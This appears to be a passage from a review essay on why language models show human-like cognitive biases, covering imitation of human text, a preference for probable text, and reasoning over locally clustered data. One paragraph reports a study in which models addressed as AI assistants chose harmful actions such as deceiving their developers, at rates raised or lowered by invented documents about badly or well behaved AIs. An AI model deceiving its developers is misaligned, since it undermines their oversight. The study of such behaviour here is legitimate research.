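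Models also tend to overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 problems about gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions for people were noisier and much less rational, with a correlation of 0.28. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes from books, articles and blog posts, so the training text makes human decisions look better than they are. If so, the weak point in the view that models copy biased people is the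 assumption that the text carries people's biases.

A defender of the imitation view could reply that people may not be very loss averse themselves. If the human coefficient is really 1.07, a model at 1.09 matches people closely. But loss aversion would then no longer be an example of a copied bias, and it would be unclear why the models did not pick up the larger figures common in the literature. Another possibility is that pretraining instils the bias and later training suppresses it. GPT-4o, Qwen and Marks and Vollberg's nine models had all been through instruction tuning. Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the role of instruction tuning in producing biases from that of pretraining.

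The most promising reply is that models copy what people write, which can differ from what people do. Marks and Vollberg also asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rate them about equally. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, showed the same asymmetry, so instruction tuning can't explain it. On a scale from −50 to +50, it rated a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. Marks and Vollberg point out that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across languages, so a model could inherit this skew from text. They have not checked this explanation against the training data.

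Payne's experiments also suggest that wording matters. Five models chose among options of equal expected value in stories about business, careers, sport and international crises. In the career story, they took the safe option in 87% of cases when the story was about avoiding losses and 42% when it was about gains, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. In a sports story, they followed the predicted pattern, choosing the riskiest tactic 86% of the time for a losing team and 1% for a team that was level. But the losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, and a coach who wants to win should gamble then. When Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form, the framing effect disappeared.

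Restating the view in this way makes it harder to test. Text contains proverbs, cheerful vocabulary, edited arguments and reports of biased experiments, which push a model toward different answers. Unless researchers measure the text before they test the model, a defender of the view can find something in the text to explain almost any result.

Plain copying also does not easily explain which errors models make. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions from the psychology literature to several models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, but mostly rational answers to all ten about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample. The literature documents human errors of both kinds, but it also gives the right answers to the belief questions, which may be why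 a large model learns them. Bini and colleagues conjecture, without testing either idea, that more training data helps models learn statistical truths and that training on human feedback makes their preferences more human.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that when models learn payoffs from experience, their average choices resemble people's, but largely because the models react so strongly to the most recent outcomes. Similar averages can therefore hide different patterns of choice. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* raises two further objections, that models exaggerate human biases and that they have some biases people could not have taught them, such as preferring text written by other language models. Exaggeration is compatible with copying. If 60% of people give the biased answer and a model learns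 this rate exactly, it will give that answer almost every time at a temperature near zero. However, the biases people could not have taught them do show that models acquire some preferences in another way.

### Changing the descriptions in the training data

The closest thing to a direct test uses descriptions of AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on versions of a corpus with different content about AI. Each model, addressed as an AI assistant, then chose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the harmful action in 45% of cases. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AIs, about 1% of the training data, raised it to 51%, and adding documents about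 well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, those about well-behaved AIs still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AIs had no effect.

So descriptions of behaviour in pretraining text can change how a model behaves, as the imitation view requires. But Tice and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of AIs and then addressed it as an AI. A model that has learned that people are loss averse may not generalise this to AI assistants, which could be one reason for the low coefficients.

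Models do pick up some beliefs from other people's thoughts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, all reflecting a single belief, such as being incapable. On types of question that were not in the training data, the models became 14 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose replies that expressed the belief. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 22.0 points when the reactions were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. Mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect. This matters because a pretraining corpus is an extreme mixture of biased answers, correct answers and arguments about which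 is which.

Models can learn to copy people's choices by training on records of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's decisions in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts such decisions well. But ordinary web text contains far fewer records of this kind, so Centaur's success is weak evidence about where an ordinary model's biases come from.

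Nobody appears to have traced a cognitive bias in a language model to human descriptions in its pretraining corpus. An experimenter could train one model without the research literature on a bias and another without people's accounts of their own choices, then compare both with a third trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed. If only removing the research literature weakened the bias, the model would have learned it from that literature. People's accounts would be much harder to filter out, because people reveal their attitudes to risk in investment advice, match reports and family anecdotes without mentioning a bias.

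## The view that models favour what is probable as text

A language model could make human-like mistakes without having read about anyone making them. On the view that models favour what is probable as text, these mistakes arise because training on next-token prediction leaves models with a lasting tendency to favour answers that are common strings of words over rarer ones. In the Linda problem, for instance, the description makes "feminist" a likely word, which favours the option that contains it.

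At temperature zero, a model always picks the token to which it assigns the highest probability, whether its answer is right or wrong. The view that models favour what is probable as text is therefore uninformative unless researchers can measure that probability independently of the question, for example by counting how often a phrase occurs in a corpus. With such a measure, the view predicts more errors when the correct answer rarely appears in text, even in problems where rarity does not affect which answer is correct.

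### Common and rare versions of the same task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based their predictions on a comparison between training and evolution. People walk upright on a spine that evolved for four legs, and some have back pain as a result. Similarly, a language model is trained to predict internet text, and this should still affect how it performs when people use it for arithmetic or code-breaking. McCoy and colleagues expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is in text, how probable the correct output is and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is.

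Their argument about outputs starts from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The last factor, P(output), is the probability of the output as text, before anyone has seen the input. It should not matter in decoding a cipher, because only one message fits the code and the first factor is zero for every other message. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some probability to wrong messages. If the code fits the correct sentence 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common, the wrong one comes out five times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that good predictors should behave as if they did this calculation, not that networks carry it out. Given the model's uncertainty, relying on P(output) is the right policy. It amounts to using base rates, which Tversky and Kahneman's subjects failed to do with the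 engineers and lawyers.

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1 or 3, the latter because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. For "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

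Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | Do the same with the ending "-uv" | 13% |

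Sorting numbers provides a check on whether reverse order is simply harder. In C4, a large corpus of web text, McCoy and colleagues counted 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order and 629 of reverse alphabetical order. The counts for ascending and descending order were much closer, at 21,562 and 31,378, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in either direction (82% and 80%). Frequency did not predict every result, since GPT-4 did better on shift ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4.

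"Embers of Autoregression" varied the probability of the answer while keeping the task the same. It took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with less expected ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places fell from 51% for the news sentences to 13% for the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53%. The probability of the input had less effect, with accuracy at encoding falling from 21% to 11%.

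These experiments involve two data properties: how common the task is and how probable the answer is. A model does better on a common task because it has had more practice, which need not involve any preference for probable answers. Only the experiments that vary the answer's probability show such a preference. Neither result looks much like human error. A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, so copying people would not explain why a model fails at 2.

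A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in text before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it produced far more tokens to solve the rarer second-letter version. The effect of output probability was more persistent. Decoding accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

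McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The reasoning is itself generated text, so the same bias towards probable text may affect each step. A model that weighs several lines of reasoning may also favour one that ends in a plausible sentence.

### Crossing validity with believability

Content effects are a closer match to the biases that psychologists study. The standard test uses syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, regardless of whether any of them is true in fact. Experimenters cross validity with believability, which gives four kinds of argument. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, illustrate them with dogs:

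| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

Someone who judged arguments only by whether the conclusion was believable would be right about valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones, and wrong about the other two combinations. The content effect is the difference in accuracy between these two pairs. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

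A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so no choice of examples lets an experimenter make a valid argument's conclusion unbelievable while keeping all its premises true. A subject who rejects the argument about dogs and cats may be reacting to the premise "All canines are cats" rather than to the conclusion.

Wason's card task shows a related effect. Most people fail it when the cards show letters and numbers, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The correct choices are "beer" and "16", because only the beer drinker or the 16-year-old could be breaking the rule. Both versions have the same logic, which is to check the case that meets the condition and the case that fails the requirement.

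### Models and people on the same problems

For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems to reduce the risk of contamination. In a later version, they gave the problems to nearly a thousand people in the UK and to five models. Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2 were base models, while Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were instruction-tuned. Each person answered one problem of each kind.

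The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are..." with "smaller than seas" or "bigger than seas". In the unbelievable version, seas were smaller than puddles. People and models were nearly always right, and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy. But Lampinen and colleagues also measured the models' confidence, as the gap in log-probability between the two answers. Models were less confident when the correct answer contradicted common knowledge, and also on questions that people took longer to answer.

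Belief had a large effect on how the models judged syllogisms. According to the fitted regressions, Chinchilla was right about 75% of the time when belief supported logic and 44% when it opposed logic. Flan-PaLM 2 scored 92% and 50%. The medium-sized PaLM 2 scored 85% when belief supported logic but 27%, well below chance, when it opposed logic. Belief also had a clear effect on people. Their most common mistake was to accept a believable conclusion whatever the logic, and they paid more attention to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. GPT-3.5, Flan-PaLM 2 and the large PaLM 2 shared this asymmetry, but Chinchilla and the medium PaLM 2 did not. Syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among arguments of the same kind.

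On the Wason task, people and models had to pick exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Most people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, were right about 38% of the time with familiar rules, such as the rule that skydivers must have a parachute, and 16% with arbitrary ones. The models generally did better than people and gained more from familiar rules. For GPT-3.5, the odds of a correct answer were about 22 times as high on a familiar rule as on an arbitrary one, compared with about three times for the slow group. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only about two dozen rules.

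In the journal version, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) also emphasise that people and models made different errors. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often and were more likely than people to choose a card that fails the rule's condition, which can't break the rule. Some of this difference depends on the scoring method. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers without correcting for how common each answer is, the models' errors sometimes looked more human, and the large PaLM 2 scored above 75% even on arbitrary rules.

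Flan-PaLM 2 performed much like its base model, the large PaLM 2, so instruction tuning is unlikely to be the main source of the content effect. Lampinen and colleagues propose two possible origins in the pretraining text. Models may copy people's bad inferences about unbelievable premises, or they may learn to rely on content because doing so helps them predict text, most of which is believable.

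### From probable statements to accepted conclusions

The second proposal needs a longer argument, and each step could fail. Believable statements are more common in text than unbelievable ones, so a model trained on that text gives them higher probability. When the model has to supply a conclusion, it therefore tends to produce a believable one, and when it has to judge a given conclusion, it tends to call a believable one valid.

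People mostly write what they believe, so believable statements are probably more common in text overall. But truth, familiarity and probability as text don't always coincide, because writers repeat famous falsehoods and seldom state what everyone knows. Lampinen and colleagues' comparison sentences can't separate these properties, because a larger language model, Gopher, generated them and the researchers discarded the false ones. Every believable sentence was therefore both probable as text and true. A better test would include well-known falsehoods and obscure truths.

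It is also unclear how closely a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training data. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the two directly, using the open Pythia models and the Pile, their training corpus. For a given context, the frequency of a next token, which an ideal predictor would reproduce, is

count(context followed by the token) / count(context).

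Izzo measured the gap between model and corpus with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If two outcomes have corpus frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.3.

In a sample balanced across rare and common, short and long contexts, the model's predictions matched the corpus counts almost perfectly for 20% of contexts. The best matches were mostly computer code and boilerplate with only one continuation. Many of the worst were contexts that occur once or twice. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so the counts give all the probability to whatever came next, while the model sensibly spreads it over many continuations. The models also matched the counts poorly for some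 contexts that occur more than 10,000 times but have many different continuations. Larger models generally came closer to the counts.

Izzo did not test reasoning problems, but the results affect what "probable as text" can mean for them. Few syllogisms in a new test will occur word for word in the training data, so the model has to estimate the probability of "some dogs are cats" from many other sentences about dogs and cats. If it does this well, its estimates will partly match which statements are true, and favouring probable text will be hard to distinguish from favouring true statements.

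Text probability should have its most direct effect when the model has to supply the conclusion, because the model then scores the competing conclusions themselves. The results are mixed. Lampinen and colleagues had Chinchilla choose among all the possible conclusions for each syllogism. It did far better than chance and showed relatively little bias, even when they scored the conclusions by raw probability, which favours common sentences. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite an earlier multiple-choice experiment in which models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not they followed. The prompt may also matter. Chinchilla did noticeably worse on the unbelievable comparisons about seas and puddles when the prompt omitted the instructions. This fits the Bayesian argument, since general plausibility should count for more when the task is less clear.

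Judging a conclusion is different, because the model's output is only "valid" or "invalid". A preference for common answers would produce the same verdict for every argument. Several models did call every argument valid when Lampinen and colleagues used raw probabilities with the standard instructions. In the main experiment, the researchers corrected for this by comparing each verdict's probability after the question with its probability after the instructions alone, and the content effect remained. A preference for a common answer therefore doesn't fully explain belief bias in judging arguments, and something must also connect the believability of the conclusion to the word "valid".

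People and models both leaned slightly towards calling arguments about invented words such as "vuffs" and "feps" valid, and Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 did so strongly. Sentences about vuffs and feps are extremely rare, so if models rejected conclusions merely for being improbable as text, they should reject these most of all. Rejection seems instead to require a conflict with something the model has learned.

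Results on altered versions of the Wason rules support the same conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues shuffled the parts of familiar rules to make new ones, such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". They also made rules that contradict expectations, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit, and kept "parachute" on one of the cards. Models scored well above chance on the shuffled rules, and the PaLM 2 models did even better on them than on the familiar ones. On the contradictory rules, performance was generally close to chance. Both kinds of rule are presumably rare in text, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People did poorly on both kinds, so the models' pattern of results does not match theirs.

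Simple measures of text probability also seem to explain little of the resemblance between models and people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a regression on everyday reasoning problems with 42 open-weight models. When a model's preference between answers was one standard deviation stronger, human accuracy on the same problem was 5.0 percentage points higher. Adding the frequency of three-word sequences and the improbability of the wording according to GPT-2, a small older model, reduced this difference only to 4.9 points. The added measures had small effects, 0.5 and 0.9 points. A larger model's probabilities might explain more of the resemblance.

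### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the connection between believability and "valid" in the models' activations. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises, with "plausible" meaning that the conclusion is true in the real world. With A for accuracy, their measure of the content effect is

CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))].

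The content effect (CE) is 0 if plausibility makes no difference to a model's answers and 1 if it decides every answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 61% of those with implausible ones. It correctly judged 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 68% of those with plausible ones, which gives a CE of 0.35. Qwen3-14B had a CE of 0.21, and its errors ran opposite to the usual human pattern. It accepted only 61% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but it correctly rejected 91% of invalid arguments with plausible ones.

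Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for how a model represents validity by averaging its activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracting their average just before it answered "invalid". The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using a separate task in which the model labelled single statements true or false. In the later layers, adding or subtracting the validity direction could reverse almost all of the model's answers about arguments, and the plausibility direction could do the same for its answers about statements.

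The validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another, had similarities to validity of between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, adding the plausibility direction made a model call arguments valid that it had called invalid, and adding the validity direction changed its answers about whether statements were true. Across combinations of models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the two directions were more similar.

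These results are good evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms to judge validity and plausibility, but the similarity may partly result from the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's own verdicts. A biased model says "valid" more often when the conclusion is plausible, so the arguments averaged for "valid" include more plausible conclusions, which would bring the two directions closer together. Ordinary English may also contribute, since people call a point "valid" when they mean it is true or reasonable. The controls rule out an effect common to all yes-or-no tasks, but not this overlap in meaning.

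The changes to activations are harder to explain in this way. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average activations when judging validity and when judging plausibility, then added 1.5 times that difference to its activations while it judged syllogisms. At the most effective layer, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.35 to 0.07 with almost no change in accuracy. Work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on the components of models is consistent with this result. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), they found a three-stage mechanism for syllogisms and other components that carry beliefs and can contaminate it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises the finding as a content-independent mechanism entangled with world knowledge.

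Shared representations do not make the bias inevitable. When the models reasoned step by step, the content effect fell to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 in Qwen3-14B, but the similarity between the directions did not change significantly across all ten models. Newer models can avoid most of the bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) found it in *BIS Reasoning 1.0* for GPT-5-nano with enough reasoning effort.

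Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models conflate validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in text also have true premises, and hence true conclusions. Training text would then contain few valid arguments for false conclusions, and a model could predict the word "valid" fairly well from the truth of the conclusion alone. On this explanation, how often validity and truth occur together matters much more than how often the conclusion appears as a sentence. The model could learn the association even if the text contained no logical errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues have not counted valid arguments with true and false conclusions in a corpus, but they cite earlier work that fine-tuned models on syllogisms with invented words to counter content effects. This approach fits the conjecture because invented words remove truth as a cue, but it can't show that pretraining text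 created the association.

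## Why step-by-step reasoning helps when facts are seen only in local clusters

Copying people and favouring probable text both require human writing to learn from. A third explanation is that the statistical structure of data can be enough to produce human-like patterns in a model, even if the data contains no human reasoning to copy. An influential early experiment with invented data concerns why people often reach better answers by working through a problem in steps. It also shows what models do when that strategy fails.

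Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that working in steps helps learners who have met facts only in overlapping clusters, even though it adds no information about the world. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia page about France names the capital, and the page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages about France mention the climate of Paris. A model trained on such pages has seen little text that would help it answer at once. After writing "Paris", it can use what it learned from pages about Paris. People are in a similar position, since they see and hear only what is near them in space and time.

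### Invented worlds seen in fragments

To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues needed data whose true probabilities they knew, so they generated it from Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For example, a net might show that rain makes pavements wet and wet pavements make people fall. Rain affects falls only through the pavement, so if you know the pavement is wet, learning that it rained tells you nothing more about falls. Statisticians say that the pavement d-separates rain from falls. Someone who has seen data on rain and pavements, and separate data on pavements and falls, can therefore work out how much rain raises the risk of falling.

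The variables in the experiment had names like X42 and values of 0 or 1. To make a training sample, a program picked one variable at random, took all the variables within a certain (usually small) number of arrows from it, and dropped each with 20% probability. The sample listed the rest in random order, as lines such as "X42=1", under a heading that named the last variable on the list. It contained no arguments or explanations. This procedure gave the data local structure, because each sample showed a small cluster of variables that strongly influence one another. In every net, the researchers also held out 25 pairs of closely related variables. The two variables in a held-out pair never appeared in the same sample, so a model could connect them only through other variables.

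After training, Prystawski and colleagues gave a model the value of one variable in a held-out pair and estimated the probability of the other variable's value, the target, in three ways. In direct prediction, they read off the model's probability for the target without any intermediate steps. In scaffolded generation, they first had the model fill in values for the best intermediate variables, in the order an ideal reasoner would use. In free generation, the model generated the intermediate variables as well as their values, until it produced the target variable's name. Because the model draws intermediate values at random, the researchers averaged ten runs for each of the two step-by-step methods.

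In free generation, the model continues the sample without having to decide to reason. Because its training samples were clusters of neighbouring variables, a likely continuation passes through variables near the ones in question.

### The reasoning gap on a short chain

Prystawski and colleagues also proved that steps help in a simpler case, where the variables form a chain and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. They assume that the learner's probabilities, q, minimise

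R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q),

where p is the distribution of the training samples and u gives every possible sample the same probability. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, which is the average loss of q on samples drawn from p. The second term pulls the learner towards treating all values as equally likely. For neighbouring variables, the best q is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. Pairs that never occur together do not enter the first term at all, so the learner's direct answer for them is uniform.

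Chaining the learned links gives, on average, an estimate of the form

λ · (true probability) + (1 − λ) · (uniform probability),

with λ between 0 and 1. The error of this estimate is 1 − λ times the error of the direct answer. Prystawski and colleagues call the difference the reasoning gap. It is a gap in statistical bias, not cognitive bias.

For example, take a chain A, B, C in which each variable is 1 with probability 0.9 if the one before it is 1, and with probability 0.1 if the one before it is 0. When A is 1, C can be 1 because B is 1 as well or in spite of B being 0, so

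P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A learner that has never seen A and C together answers 0.5 for C, which is 0.32 below the true answer of 0.82. Suppose it has learned each link as a mix of 80% truth and 20% uniform guess. It then estimates 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 where the true value is 0.9, and 0.18 where the true value is 0.1. (The first estimate matches the true answer for C only by coincidence.) Chaining these links gives 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70, which is still too low, but only by 0.12.

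Errors in the links accumulate, so the benefit shrinks with distance. Across five such links, the true probability is 0.66, but the chained estimate is only 0.55. The proof also requires the links to be symmetric, as these are. There is no gap if the true answer is 0.5.

### What the trained models did

For the main experiment, Prystawski and colleagues used ten nets of 100 variables each. They generated a million samples from each net and trained a small version of GPT-2, with 32.6 million weights, from scratch on 921.6 million tokens. They chose nets with strong dependencies because, if distant variables had hardly influenced each other, a model could have done well by always giving the target's overall frequency.

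They trained further models on two kinds of control data. In the first, the values came from the right net, but the program chose the clusters using the arrows of a different net. These samples were as fragmented as before, but their variables mostly had little to do with one another. In the second, each sample included nearly all the variables but always left out one member of each held-out pair.

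When models trained on data with the correct local structure, free and scaffolded generation both estimated the held-out probabilities significantly more accurately than direct prediction. Making the models fill in irrelevant variables first did not help, so the benefit did not come from producing more text before the answer. Direct prediction was nearly perfect for closely related pairs that had appeared together in training, which suggests that the models needed intermediate steps for the held-out pairs because they had not seen those variables together. Models trained on the wrong clusters never learned reliable relationships that they could combine step by step. When models trained on fully observed data, free generation was no better than direct prediction.

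Models trained on the correct clusters also tended to produce useful steps without help. In 70% of their free-generation traces, the intermediate variables d-separated the starting variable from the target, compared with 34% after training on the wrong clusters. Models trained on fully observed data reached 69%, probably because they generated so many variables that they included the right ones anyway. A trace did not have to be complete to be useful, since free generation was almost as accurate as scaffolded generation.

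Models also needed less training data when they learned from local clusters and reasoned step by step. Prystawski and colleagues found that a model trained on full samples, with no pairs kept apart, needed about 650 million tokens for direct prediction to become as accurate as free generation was after about 200 million tokens of local data. They suggest that this may help explain why people learn from less data than language models do.

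The two controls nearly show that local structure is minimal in the sense defined earlier. Reasoning stops helping when either the samples are no longer small clusters or the clusters no longer match what influences what. The researchers did not vary the strength of the dependencies, though they consider it an important precondition.

Averaging over ten runs was important to this result, because the step-by-step estimates were more accurate than direct prediction only with more than three runs. With one or two runs, their errors were larger on average, because a single run relies on particular intermediate values that may be wrong. Chatbot users usually see a single chain of thought, but many everyday problems have intermediate steps that are much less uncertain than those in this invented world.

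### Falling back on overall frequencies

When the models failed to use the evidence, their answers tended towards the target's marginal probability, which is how often the target is 1 overall. This is the reverse of base-rate neglect, which Tversky and Kahneman's subjects showed when they judged from a personality sketch whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer and ignored the mix of the two in the group. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, a model that falls back on the marginal would put the chance of an engineer at 70%, regardless of the sketch.

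The tendency was strongest after training on the wrong clusters, where the mean squared difference between the direct predictions and the marginals was between 0.02 and 0.03. After training on the correct clusters it was about 0.12, so those models' direct guesses were often far from the marginals. The contrast makes sense because variables in the wrong clusters are nearly independent, so the marginal is close to the best possible prediction on the training data, even though it gives wrong answers about the net.

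The theorem instead predicts a uniform direct answer for an unseen pair, which means 0.5 for a variable with two values. In the chain A, B, C, this is the same as the fallback to marginals if A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because every marginal is then 0.5. But if a variable is 1 in 90% of cases, the theorem predicts 0.5 and the fallback gives 0.9. The uniform guess comes from the second term of R(q), which is an assumption of the proof, whereas a real network has learned how common each value is from the samples in which the variable appears. Prystawski and colleagues note that a version of the theorem with marginals in place of uniform guesses would not need symmetric links, but they leave open why transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models, fall back on marginals.

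### People on a chain of lights

*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) tested whether people behave similarly. Participants learned about a machine with five lights in a row, where neighbouring lights were either always in the same state or always in opposite states. They practised on neighbouring pairs until they were almost always right, then predicted one light from another for every possible pair. Half of the 162 people included in the analysis had five seconds per question.

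People were less accurate on pairs they had not practised, and those without a time limit took about 1.7 seconds longer on them. Time pressure lowered accuracy at every distance, and slightly more for the practised pairs. The researchers had expected it to hurt the unpractised pairs most, because it would leave no time for steps. People seem to have worked through the same steps under time pressure but made more mistakes in each. Because two mistakes cancel out, someone who gets each step wrong 10% of the time would be right 90% of the time over one step, 82% over two and 70% over four.

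Small GPT-2 models trained on the same pairs showed a similar decline when Prystawski and Goodman read their predictions from earlier layers, which leaves less computation for each step. This similarity is limited evidence that people and the models share a mechanism. A diagram of the machine stayed on the screen, so participants always knew which steps to take, and the researchers made the models follow the same steps. Prystawski and Goodman also acknowledge that other accounts, such as careful reasoning that stops when time runs out, might fit the human results.

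### Facts from separate documents

Large models trained on ordinary language have a similar difficulty with facts they learn separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models could recall the individual facts and usually answered correctly if they could write out the intermediate step. Without that step, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included hundreds of direct answers to similar questions about other people.

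The failure depended on where the facts had appeared. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document or in the prompt, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine them without writing out its reasoning, as one would expect if direct answers depend on seeing facts together. But the same model also directly answered about 20% of questions that combined an invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining, such as who created a fictional person's favourite programming language. Separating facts in the training data therefore makes direct inference harder but does not always prevent it. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why pretrained facts were easier to use.

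*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyses how training changes a network's weights. It proves, for a simplified case, that strengthening the associations from A to B and from B to C does not necessarily strengthen one from A to C. The proof does not assume a pull towards uniform guesses, so it supports the idea of a reasoning gap under different assumptions.

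A model can also know the links between facts without knowing which ones to use. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small models on fragments of longer chains, with unrelated letters mixed in. Each letter's value in a chain came from the previous one by addition or subtraction. Given the correct steps so far, the models calculated the next value almost perfectly, but they almost never produced the right sequence of letters unless the prompt contained worked examples. Performance also improved markedly once the fragments were at least 30% as long as the full chain. This test was stricter than free generation, in which a model can go through irrelevant variables before reaching the target. The results suggest that the spontaneous steps in Prystawski and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to problems that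 require one particular route.

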